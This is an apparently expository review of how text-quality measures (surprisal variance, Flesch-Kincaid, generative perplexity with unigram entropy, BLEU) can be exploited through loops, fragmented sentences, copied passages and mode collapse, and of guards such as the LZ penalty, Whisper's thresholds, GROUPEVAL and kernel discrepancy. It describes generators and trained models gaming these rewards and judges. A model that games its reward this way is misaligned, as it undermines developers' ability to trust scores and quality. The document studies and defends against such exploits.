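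### Beam search and even surprisal

The best argument for evenness in generated text comes from translation. Beam search produces good sentences even though exact search often returns an empty translation. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell asked what beam search might be optimising instead. For the simplest case, greedy decoding, they found that it gives the exact solution to this problem when $\lambda$ is very large:

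$$\arg\max_y\left[\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_{t}\left(u_t(y_t)-\min_{v}u_t(v)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $u_t(y_t)$ is the surprisal of the chosen token at step $t$, and the minimum is the lowest surprisal available at that step. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary exact search. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty rules out every choice except the most probable token, so the search becomes greedy decoding. A similar formula for sets of partial sentences gives beam search.

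This penalty discourages high surprisal at any single step. Exact search can choose one very surprising token if the rest then have low surprisal, and in the extreme case it ends the translation immediately. Greedy decoding and narrow beams rarely choose such tokens, so the surprisals of their translations stay low and fairly even.

The team tested the idea on German-English and English-French translation models. Strengthening the penalty in exact search made surprisal more even and raised BLEU almost to the level of beam search. The penalties also reduced the usual drop in beam search's scores as the beam widens. On 1,000 English-French sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 with five candidates but only 14.7 with 500. All the alternatives scored at least 35.1 with 500 candidates.

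One of those alternatives, dividing the log-probability by length, also prevented most of the decline. Much of the decline therefore probably came from wide beams producing translations that are too short, so the result is only weak evidence that evenness itself improves a translation.

The comparison between penalties points the same way. Two of them measured evenness directly. One was the variance, and the other was the squared difference between neighbouring surprisals. These did worst of all the penalties tried, which Meister and colleagues attribute to their not penalising high surprisal. A penalty on the sum of squared surprisals did better, and simple algebra shows what it adds:

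$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_t^2=n\,\bar u^{\,2}+n\,\mathrm{Var}$$

The sum of squares therefore penalises a high mean as well as high variance. Among the table's sequences, it is 36 for (3, 3, 3, 3), 144 for (6, 6, 6, 6) and 72 for (0, 6, 0, 6). But it is zero for the loop, so it would be a poor guide to open-ended writing, where no source sentence limits the content.

### A variance penalty in training

A variance penalty can do some good when the text is fixed. Wei, Meister and Cotterell added one to the ordinary training objective:

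$$\text{loss}=-\log P(\text{text})+\beta\times\mathrm{Var}$$

The researchers calculated both terms on human sentences, so the model couldn't reduce the variance by writing easier text. It could only change the probabilities it assigned to those sentences, and the first term penalised changes that made them less probable overall. They trained small models on parliamentary debates or Wikipedia articles in ten languages, with either the variance penalty or the one on neighbouring surprisals.

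At least one of the two penalties significantly improved perplexity in every language. The gains were small, ranging from 0.4% in French to 2.9% in Tagalog for the better penalty, and were largest in the two languages with the least training data. Label smoothing, another way of making a model less confident, worsened perplexity on the two English datasets where it was tested. This suggests that the penalties didn't help merely because any regularization would help a small model.

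The penalty also didn't make the output flat. The table compares 10,000 sampled sentences from each of two models trained on English debates.

| | No penalty | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 22.9 | 24.0 |
| Estimated entropy of the generator, per sentence | 69.6 | 79.4 |
| Different two-token sequences | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| Different four-token sequences | 90.9% | 93.3% |

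Longer sentences have more total entropy, but length explains only part of the increase, since entropy per token also rose from about 3.0 to 3.3.

A penalty on unevenness may have produced more variety because a model can lower the variance on fixed text by becoming less sure of the easy words, which makes its samples more varied. In the extreme case, a model that gives each of 64,000 tokens the same probability assigns every token a surprisal of $\ln 64{,}000$, or 11.1. Its variance is then zero on any human sentence, but its samples would be random strings. When the model chooses the text itself, it can instead lower the variance by writing only easy words, so the same penalty can push its output towards loops.

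When Wei and colleagues strengthened the penalty, they began to see a trade-off between evenness and perplexity. Perplexity was best at $\beta=0.03$. At $\beta=0.07$ it was back to about the level of the model without a penalty, although the variance had fallen from 17.8 to 15.8. They suggest that pushing too hard for evenness leads to unnatural language with strange word choices. That seems likely, but they inferred it from the perplexity scores and didn't report samples from the models with the strongest penalties.

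### The contours of human writing

Long human texts are uneven, and some of the unevenness follows their structure. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) measured the surprisal of every token in 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and 256 specialist texts in Spanish. They first predicted each token's surprisal from its length and the previous token's surprisal, then added information about its position in the text.

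They described the structure of each text first by its paragraphs and sentences, then with Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into clauses and groups them into larger and larger units according to their purpose, such as elaborating on a point. Both descriptions improved the predictions in both languages, and the rhetorical structure was generally more useful. However, the improvement accounts for only a small part of the rise and fall in surprisal.

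Tsipidi and colleagues suggest other reasons for the remaining variation, though they didn't test them. Writers may use surprising passages to hold the reader's attention or repeat themselves to help readers absorb a difficult point, and rhyme and metre make some words easier to predict. If even some of these suggestions are right, a strong variance penalty would remove features that writers included deliberately, because the formula penalizes a surprising turn in an argument in the same way as a misplaced word.

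Readers' ratings give limited support to this view. Venkatraman and colleagues, whose comparison found human replies less even than GPT-2's, also had people rate replies for relevance, interest and whether they kept the conversation going. Overall, evenness did not correlate with the ratings. When the team compared replies of similar average surprisal, the better-rated ones tended to be less even, but only among very predictable and very surprising replies. Some of these groups contained only one or two dozen replies, and the correlations varied between kinds of rating. The results are a reason not to reward evenness, but they are weak evidence for rewarding unevenness instead.

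Machine text isn't always more even than human text either. Jon expected machine translations to smooth out surprising passages and compared them with human translations of books, news and a poem by Oscar Wilde. The machine translations were generally as uneven as the human ones or more so. Translation errors could explain some of this, because a wrong word is usually surprising. When he excluded machine translations that a quality-scoring program rated poorly, the human translation of the poem was less even than the machine ones, but the other texts still showed no clear difference. In a separate English-Czech test, one machine system was usually the most even translator and another was among the least even. Jon concludes that there is no reliable proof yet that machine translation is more even than human translation. He notes that the models he used to score surprisal were trained on human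 text and may overestimate the surprisal of machine text.

The variance depends on the information given to the scoring model as well as on the wording. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) used a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to measure surprisal with and without visual information. The variance was 36% to 40% lower with visual information in Czech, Danish, German and Greek, but only 1.4% lower in Arabic. A word that is hard to predict from the text alone may be easy to predict for someone looking at the scene.

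### Less varied words with less even surprisal

Text can be flat because its vocabulary is narrow or because its surprisal varies little, and an experiment on reading times shows that these don't always go together. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 so that their surprisals better predicted how long people looked at each word. They used eye-tracking records of people reading newspaper articles, mixed fiction and non-fiction, and a combination of Wikipedia sentences and film reviews. The reward was the accuracy of a simple formula that predicted reading time from a word's surprisal, length and frequency, and the reward didn't include variance or diversity.

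They then had the models continue the openings of news articles. These are the results for GPT-2 Large after training on the mixed fiction and non-fiction:

| Training | Surprisal variance | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.69 | 84.8% |
| Reading times | 11.27 | 68.9% |
| Reading times with a KL penalty | 5.14 | 76.8% |

Both trained versions used fewer different words than the original model, but surprisal became less even without the KL penalty and more even with it. Across all three model sizes and sets of records, surprisal became less even without the penalty in all nine cases, and the share of different words fell in eight. With the penalty, surprisal became more even in eight cases, and the share of different words fell in all nine.

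Repetition may explain how text can become less varied while its surprisal becomes less even. Occasional repeats raise the variance of surprisal, and only a long loop lowers it. Someone who checked only surprisal variance could therefore mistake the text in the second row of the table for livelier writing.

Kiegeland and colleagues suggest that training on reading times might promote even surprisal, but say this needs more research. Their caution seems right, since the direction of the effect depended on the KL penalty. The models were also never rewarded for low variance, so the experiment can't show what such a reward would do.

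### Short sentences and the Flesch-Kincaid grade

Readability formulas can flatten text in another way, because they count words and syllables and ignore meaning. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which goes back to work that Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) did for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

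$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

Take this sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables: "The council closed the bridge because engineers had found cracks that inspectors missed last winter when heavy snowdrifts covered them." Its grade is

$$0.39\times20+11.8\times1.5-15.59=9.9$$

Now put a full stop after every fifth word: "The council closed the bridge. Because engineers had found cracks. That inspectors missed last winter. When heavy snowdrifts covered them." The words and syllables are the same, but there are now four sentences:

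$$0.39\times5+11.8\times1.5-15.59=4.1$$

The formula rates this version almost six school grades easier, but three of its sentences are fragments, and a reader has to reconstruct the connections between them.

The lowest possible Flesch-Kincaid grade is −3.4, which any series of one-syllable words gets if a full stop follows each word. "Go. Go. Go." gets this grade, and so would a random list of such words. Ordinary simple sentences can also score below zero. *Flesch Kincaid Readability*, a page of Relari's software documentation, gives the example "The cat sat on the mat", which scores −1.45. Shuffling the words within a sentence doesn't change its grade.

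The Flesch-Kincaid formula was designed to describe texts that people had written without trying to get a good grade from it. In such texts, long sentences and long words often go with difficult material. The link weakens when a system can shorten its sentences to get a better grade. Text simplification systems, which rewrite difficult text in easier language, have a reason to do this. Ito and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate simplification with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and they advise caution because it can mislead.

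Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, altered the output of recent simplification systems and found that they could greatly improve its Flesch-Kincaid grade while barely changing its BLEU and SARI scores. SARI was designed for simplification and considers which words a system keeps, adds and deletes. Evaluating a system on all three measures would therefore give little protection against this manipulation. They recommend reporting the components of the Flesch-Kincaid formula, such as sentence length, and using them to understand what a system does rather than to rank it.

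Splitting sentences can help readers, but the Flesch-Kincaid grade rewards it without limit. For *The Fewer Splits are Better*, Nomoto (2023) asked online workers to judge complex sentences that had been split into two or three. Splitting a sentence in two improved readability more than splitting it in three. If the words stayed the same, the grade would favour three sentences over two, and four over three. Training a system on the grade alone would therefore reward splits beyond the point where they helped, and could reduce the text to a series of short statements with little to show how one led to the next.

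### Sameness after training on human preferences

Many chat models also become less varied when developers train them to produce answers that people prefer. Their answers become more like one another, whereas a variance penalty or a readability formula changes the wording within each answer. A model could have either problem alone, giving every user the same lively, well-paced story or writing about a thousand subjects entirely in five-word sentences.

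Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the reward. Suppose that raters value quality but also slightly prefer familiar text, which a language model would find probable. If $q(y)$ is the quality of an answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiarity, the reward is

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

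With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

This is the same sharpening that confidence rewards produce, with an added term for quality. If two answers are equally good and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ raise the exponent to 6 and the first answer's share from 60% to 92%, even if the raters don't dislike the second answer.

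Answers can become more alike in meaning without becoming more repetitive in wording. In the 2025 experiments with DARLING, training for quality alone made a Llama model's answers much more alike in meaning but hardly changed distinct-4, a measure of variety in wording. That result doesn't show that rewarding familiar text was the cause, because any reward that consistently gives a few answers the highest scores can reduce variety, even if the scores have nothing to do with familiarity.

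Any preference for familiar text probably has limits, since GPT-2's most predictable stories tended to get low ratings. But GPT-2 was a weak model, and its highly predictable text often consisted of loops or empty remarks. Someone comparing two competent answers from a current model might still choose the more familiar one.

No published study appears to tie the flat style of deployed models to training or selection on a variance measure. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) provides evidence that machine text has a different rhythm from human text. It describes a detector that tells the two apart using the variance of surprisal and how surprisal changes from one token to the next. A detector can use such a difference whatever caused it, so its success doesn't show how the difference arose.

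Ordinary decoding is a simpler explanation for at least some of the evenness, because it can produce unusually even text without any reward for evenness. Greedy decoding produced the most even replies in the dialogue experiment, although it doesn't measure variance. Nucleus sampling also tends to even out surprisal, because it discards the least probable tokens at each step.

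## What guards against these exploits, and what still gets through

Researchers have devised guards against most of these exploits. Some change the formula, some alter decoding, and some add a second measure on which the exploit would score badly. A guard usually stops the exploit it was designed for but leaves others open. Similarly, the KL penalty slowed the collapse of confidence training but did not prevent it.

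### Clipping repeated words

BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human reference translation, starting from the share of its words that also occur in the reference. A string of common words could score well on that share alone. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, who introduced BLEU in 2002, gave the example of "the the the the the the the" as a translation whose reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the plain share is 7/7. BLEU clips the count, crediting a word no more often than it occurs in a reference. *The* occurs twice, so the share falls to 2/7.

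Clipping removes the reward for repetition, but it ignores word order. "The mat is on the cat" uses exactly the words of the reference and scores 6/6. BLEU therefore also counts longer sequences, and this candidate scores 4/5 for two-word sequences, 1/4 for three and 0/3 for four. Very short candidates can also score well, since the single word *the* scores 1/1, so BLEU separately penalizes output shorter than the reference.

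All these repairs require a human translation for comparison. Open-ended writing has no such reference to show how often a word should occur.

### Penalties during decoding

A decoding penalty needs no reference. Before choosing each token, the program lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. *LZ Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) examines the two standard versions. The repetition penalty is the same however often a token has occurred, while the frequency penalty grows with every occurrence.

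Suppose a looping token has a raw score of 12 and the best new token has 7. A fixed deduction of 2 for repeated tokens leaves the looping token ahead by 10 to 7, however many times it has appeared. A deduction of more than 5 would break the loop, but it would also apply to every space and full stop, making the text incoherent. A frequency penalty of 0.3 per occurrence breaks the loop after 17 occurrences. But in a long solution that already contains 200 full stops, it lowers the full stop's score by 60 points, so the model can hardly end a sentence.

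The frequency penalty can also produce degenerate text. When Ginart and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.3 to QwQ-32B with greedy decoding, the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

Their alternative, the LZ penalty, looks for repeated sequences. It borrows the matching method of LZ77, the compression algorithm behind gzip's pointers. For each possible next token $a$, the program works out how many extra bits $\Delta(a)$ a compressor would need to store it, and adjusts the token's raw score $\ell(a)$:

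$$\ell(a)\leftarrow\ell(a)+\alpha\,\Delta(a)$$

A token that is hard to compress therefore gains. Copying $L$ tokens from a distance of $D$ costs $\log_2 L+\log_2 D+1$ bits, and storing a token outright costs $\log_2 V+1$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and the recommended $\alpha=0.15$, these costs give roughly the following adjustments:

| Next token | Extra bits | Added to its raw score |
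|---|---|---|
| absent from the window of earlier text | 18 | 2.7 |
| occurs 8 tokens back, but wouldn't extend a repeated sequence | 4 | 0.6 |
| would extend a repeated sequence | at most 1 | at most 0.15 |

A new token gains about 2.55 points on a token that would continue a loop, which multiplies its odds against that token by about 13. A full stop is also at a disadvantage to new tokens, but the disadvantage doesn't grow as more full stops appear.

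Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using AIME problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They allowed up to 24,000 tokens per answer and ran each test five times. The LZ penalty almost eliminated loops, even under greedy decoding, without reducing accuracy. With the repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures. The frequency penalty failed badly even at 0.1. The LZ penalty slowed QwQ-32B by only 0.03%.

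The strength of the penalty may need adjusting for other models, because 0.1 was sometimes too weak in these tests and 0.2 sometimes too strong. The program ignores anything beyond its 512-token window, so a model could repeat a 600-token passage indefinitely. The penalty also doesn't affect a model that keeps returning to the same failed idea in different words.

### Whisper's two thresholds

Another option is to check the model's output and try again if it looks wrong. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, does this with two measures that have opposite weaknesses. It first transcribes a segment of speech at temperature 0. In the 2022 paper that introduced it, Whisper retries if the mean log-probability is below −1 or the gzip compression ratio is above 2.4. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0.

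A loop passes the first check because its repeats raise the mean log-probability, but it fails the second because gzip compresses it too much. Random letters easily pass the second check but fail the first because their log-probability is far too low. A transcript that passes both must be predictable to the model without repeating itself much.

Whisper also uses thresholds instead of maximising a score. A transcript with a compression ratio of 1.8 has no advantage over one with 2.2, so the check doesn't push the output towards noise, as a reward for low compressibility would.

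A fluent sentence that nobody spoke can pass both checks, since it may be both probable and varied. A phrase that recurs only three or four times may also pass, because gzip saves little on short text. The compression ratio limit of 2.4 suits Whisper's 30-second segments but not every use. It would have rejected the file of journalists' articles, whose ratio was 2.615.

### Why averaging per-text scores rewards collapse

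Whisper checks one transcript at a time, which is appropriate because each recording has essentially one right transcript. A system for open-ended writing should also vary its outputs, and averaging scores computed separately for each output cannot ensure that it does.

Let $s(x)$ be any score that depends on one text $x$ alone, with higher scores better, and let $G(x)$ be the probability that a generator writes that text. The generator's average score is

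$$\sum_x G(x)\,s(x)\;\le\;\max_x s(x)$$

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. The two sides are equal if the generator always writes the text with the highest score. If three stories earn 9, 7 and 6 out of 10, a generator that writes all three equally often averages 7.3, and one that always writes the first gets 9.

Franca and Tong point out that a generator can get the top score from any judge that reads texts separately by repeating the one text that judge scores highest. Generative perplexity is a special case, in which the score $s(x)$ is the scorer's log-probability. Replacing GPT-2 Large with a much better model, or with a panel of careful readers, would make the repeated text better, but a generator could still get the top score by writing nothing else.

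### Why adding unigram entropy isn't enough

Unigram entropy, which researchers report alongside generative perplexity, is also an average of per-text scores, so the pair has a similar weakness. Amin, Yin and Khanna proved in September 2026 that a generator needs at most two different texts to reach any optimal trade-off between two such averages (*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*).

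Every possible text can be plotted as a point, with its mean surprisal on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. A generator's average surprisal and average entropy are a weighted average of these points, so they lie within the polygon that a rubber band would form around them. The best trade-offs lie on the polygon's edge. Each side joins two texts, so a generator can reach any point on that side by writing only those two texts in the right proportions.

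Suppose one document has a mean surprisal of 1.6 and a unigram entropy of 5.2, and another of the same length has 2.0 and 5.8. A generator that outputs each of them half the time averages 1.8 and 5.5. Its generative perplexity is 6.0, while human web text with about the same entropy scored 17.1. Both documents can be readable, so the exploit works without incoherent word lists like those from Franca and Tong's samplers.

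*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) extended the result from the best scores to all scores. For any generator whose texts have equal length, some generator that writes at most three of those texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and mean unigram entropy. This follows because the polygon divides into triangles with a text at each corner, so every point in it lies in a triangle and can be reproduced by a mixture of that triangle's three texts.

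Collecting more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the two averages more precise. Adding more averaged scores doesn't help much either because, by the same reasoning in more dimensions, eleven texts are enough to match any generator on ten such scores.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that copies of one real passage can outscore the set of texts it came from on both generative perplexity and entropy. From 512 web texts, they took those with above-average unigram entropy and chose the one with the lowest perplexity. Copying it 512 times gave a generative perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735, compared with 15.14 and 5.443 for the original texts.

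### Judging outputs in groups

Amin and colleagues' remedy is GROUPEVAL, in which a language model reads eight outputs from one generator together, without knowing which generator wrote them. The model rates each output for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degeneration, and these ratings give a quality score from 0 to 10. It then sorts the usable outputs into kinds that differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure. Paraphrases count as the same kind, as do copies of a template with the names changed.

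If $n$ is the number of outputs, $V$ the number that are usable and $p_k$ the share of usable outputs of kind $k$, the diversity score is

$$10\times\frac{V}{n}\times\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log n}$$

Eight usable outputs of different kinds score 10, and eight copies of one text score 0. A generator with only two documents scores at most 3.33, which it reaches when each appears four times. The proof about collapse doesn't apply to this score because the score isn't an average over separate texts.

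The researchers used GROUPEVAL to compare two ways of sampling from the diffusion model MDLM. The standard method has a temperature of 1 and 64-bit arithmetic. The other has a temperature of 0.9 and the 32-bit arithmetic whose rounding had made earlier comparisons unfair. With 64 steps, the results were:

| | Standard | Temperature 0.9, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 154.9 | 41.3 |
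| Unigram entropy | 5.71 | 5.27 |
| Judged quality | 4.69 | 5.00 |
| Judged diversity | 8.28 | 8.79 |

Unigram entropy fell while judged diversity rose, so treating every fall in entropy as a loss of variety would have meant rejecting the better sampler. Part of the explanation is that fewer outputs were unusable: 6.6% with 16 steps, down from 13.3%. All five judge models preferred the second method for quality at each of four step counts. The improvement in perplexity was therefore partly real, but the comparison changed temperature and precision together, so it can't show how rounding alone affected quality.

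GROUPEVAL and perplexity gave conflicting results for DiDi-Instruct, a later model designed to write well in few steps. In eight comparisons, GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base gave its text 1.5 to 4.7 times lower perplexity than MDLM's. Yet GROUPEVAL's main judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of the eight and equal in the other, and rated its diversity higher in all eight. The researchers noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text, which lowers perplexity and can leave unigram entropy high. A better scorer didn't solve the problem, as the much newer Qwen3-8B-Base agreed almost completely with GPT-2 Large.

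Each side of these comparisons had only 40 outputs, or five groups of eight. Nobody has thoroughly checked the judge's scores against human ones. Groups of eight are also too small to reveal a moderate collapse. If a generator picked at random from 100 stored documents, a group of eight would contain 7.7 different ones on average, so its diversity score could be close to 10.

### Comparing whole collections of text

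Measures that compare whole collections, such as MAUVE, can detect that kind of collapse if the samples are numerous enough. Jiang and colleagues propose another, Kernel Text Discrepancy. GPT-2 Large reads each text, and a program summarises its internal representations of the tokens as a list of numbers. A formula $k$ then gives the similarity of any two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. If $X$ and $X'$ are different human texts and $Y$ and $Y'$ are separate outputs of the generator, the discrepancy is

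$$\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

It is zero if both collections have the same distribution. If the generator always writes the same text, the middle term rises to 1, its maximum.

The team tested the measures on 1,024 real web texts and on five altered collections of the same size. Every alteration improved generative perplexity:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE | Kernel discrepancy |
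|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 5.436 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied throughout | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| A passage repeated within each text | 4.62 | 5.263 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.584 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Repetitive texts mixed with joined ones | 11.37 | 5.441 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

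In the last row, averaging hides two faults. The repetitive texts have unusually low entropy and the joined texts have unusually high entropy, so their average looks normal.

Both collection measures rank real text first, but the kernel discrepancy of the last two collections is small by the standards of trained models. In a separate comparison, the autoregressive baseline scored 0.017, the diffusion model RePlaid 0.026 to 0.028, Duo 0.056 and MDLM 0.073. A program that joins unrelated human passages could therefore rank above some trained models, probably because most of its text is human-written. A generator that recited its training data would be even harder to detect.

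The result also depends on how the measure represents a text. In a test with shorter texts, Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of each with tokens from elsewhere. MAUVE barely changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.958, while generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2. Shuffling four blocks of each text had a similar effect. Doubling the spaces between words, which would hardly bother a reader, cut MAUVE to 0.073 and improved generative perplexity to 14.3.

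Franca and Tong likewise found that the choice of representation mattered more than the formula. MAUVE and three other collection measures ranked systems almost identically when they all used representations from the same model. Switching to a different representation model moved ELF-M, a diffusion model, from second place to ninth.

The kernel discrepancy can also miss rare failures. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs is broken and the rest match human text perfectly, the discrepancy is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, which is only 0.0002 when 1% of outputs are broken. If one output in a thousand is broken, a sample of 512 will contain no broken outputs about 60% of the time. Researchers therefore need to count serious errors separately.

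### Position-wise entropy

A simpler check on variety is position-wise entropy, which is the entropy of the tokens at one position, such as the tenth, across all the outputs, averaged over positions. Periodic-400 writes the same list every time, so its position-wise entropy is zero. The two-document generator can't exceed $\ln 2$ (0.69), and the three-text generator can't exceed $\ln 3$ (1.10).

Franca and Tong relate this average, $H_{\text{pos}}$, to the generator's entropy over whole texts of $L$ tokens:

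$$H(G)=L\,H_{\text{pos}}-\mathrm{TC}$$

TC, the total correlation, measures how much the tokens at different positions depend on one another. It is never negative, so $L\,H_{\text{pos}}$ is an upper limit on the generator's entropy. A low $L\,H_{\text{pos}}$ therefore proves that variety is low, but variety can also be low when $L\,H_{\text{pos}}$ is high, if TC is large.

The Mirror sampler exploits this by copying the first half of a passage into the second, which doesn't make any position look less varied. The upper limit is then twice the true entropy. A small change to Periodic-400 would make the gap much larger. If the program started its list at a random place each time, each of the 400 tokens would appear equally often at every position. Position-wise entropy would then be $\ln 400$, or 5.99, even though the program could write only 400 different texts. Each text would still repeat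 one list, so generative perplexity should stay about as low as before.

Subtracting position-wise entropy from the perplexity formula doesn't produce a safe score either. Franca and Tong suggest dividing generative perplexity by $\exp(H_{\text{pos}})$ where researchers need to keep using it, which removes the reward for writing one text every time. The logarithm of the adjusted score is

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{TC}}{L}$$

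where $R$ is the scorer. A generator can lower this by imitating the scorer better or by making its positions depend more on one another. Good grammar creates such dependence, but so does copying the first half of a text into the second.

### Coding divergence

Franca and Tong also introduced Jeffreys coding divergence, which compares collections of text without using a language model's representations. It fits one compressor to human text and another to a system's outputs. Each compressor learns which bytes tend to follow which, then compresses new text of the other kind. The measure is based on how many more bits per byte this takes than using the matching compressor.

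Compressing human text with a compressor fitted to the system's outputs tests coverage. If the system never writes recipes, that compressor compresses human recipes poorly. Compressing the outputs with a compressor fitted to human text tests fidelity, since strings that people don't write take more space. The coverage test scores fixed human text, so a system can't improve its score by choosing text that is easy to compress.

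The measure gave all four simple samplers worse scores than every trained system on OpenWebText. Periodic-400 scored 3.972, compared with 0.080 for Plaid, the best trained system. But Mirror scored 0.479, only slightly worse than CoBit-M, the worst trained system, at 0.456. The compressors use a limited stretch of preceding text and mostly detect local patterns. They would probably miss much of the damage when a program joins long, unrelated human passages, because only the joins look unusual.

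On the news sentences of LM1B, a diffusion model called RDLM had the best coding divergence score. But its MAUVE score was only 0.071, and its generative perplexity was 319.9, the highest of all. That perplexity alone wouldn't prove that the text was bad, but the measures disagree so much that someone needs to read the samples.

### Model judges

A language model that judges text directly is a better guide to readability than one used only for its probabilities. Some evidence suggests that such judges can recognise good work, not just fluent prose. Amin and colleagues had a judge rate solutions to school mathematics and programming problems without seeing the answers or tests. It rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 91% of the time in mathematics and about 96% in programming.

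However, a judge that compares single passages can't detect that a system keeps writing the same thing. In Franca and Tong's comparison, Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the 12 trained systems, even though CoBit-M's outputs resembled one another. A ranking that combined six measures of each system's outputs as a collection put it last.

Judges can also disagree. When Amin and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of DiDi-Instruct and switched it to 32-bit arithmetic, its perplexity roughly halved, but the main judge's verdicts showed no clear change in quality and another judge's favored the original. Using several judges reduces reliance on one model's preferences. Showing them groups of outputs helps guard against collapse, although a system trained on their verdicts might still learn to exploit them, as the models trained on semantic diversity sometimes did with that measure.

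### A working test for a new measure

Franca and Tong recommend checking that any proposed measure ranks simple generators last. The best way to start is to work out from the formula which text would maximise the measure, regardless of whether anyone would want to read it. Repeating one text for every output always maximises an average over separate texts. A mixture of two texts maximises a measure that depends on two averages, and noise maximises one that rewards low compressibility.

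The next step is to score that output beside human text and text from several simple generators. A useful set would include a loop, random words, a repeated list of common words, one good human passage copied throughout, and unrelated human passages joined together. Jiang and colleagues also score a second sample of human text, which shows how much the result varies by chance. If the measure ranks any of the bad outputs above human text, developers should not use it as a training reward or to rank systems on text they write.

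The following results show how the test works:

| Measure | Exploit | Exploit's score | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity, low | short list of common tokens, repeated | 4.73 | 17.1 |
| Generative perplexity, low, with unigram entropy, high | one passage copied throughout | 6.43 and 5.735 | 14.91 and 5.436 |
| Compression ratio, low | random letters | 1.68 | 2.277 |
| MAUVE, high | one passage copied throughout | 0.004 | 0.962 |
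| Kernel discrepancy, low | repetitive texts mixed with joined ones | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The first three measures fail against these exploits, and the last two pass. The result depends on the settings of the simple generators, since generative perplexity would have passed with the 400-token list. Anyone running the test should therefore tune each generator for its best possible score.

A measure that fails the test can still be used to flag bad output, as compression is in Whisper. Passing shows only that a measure resists the exploits somebody tried, and others may emerge during training. Developers should keep reading the highest-scoring outputs during training. When they find a new exploit, they can write a simple program that reproduces it and add that program to the test.
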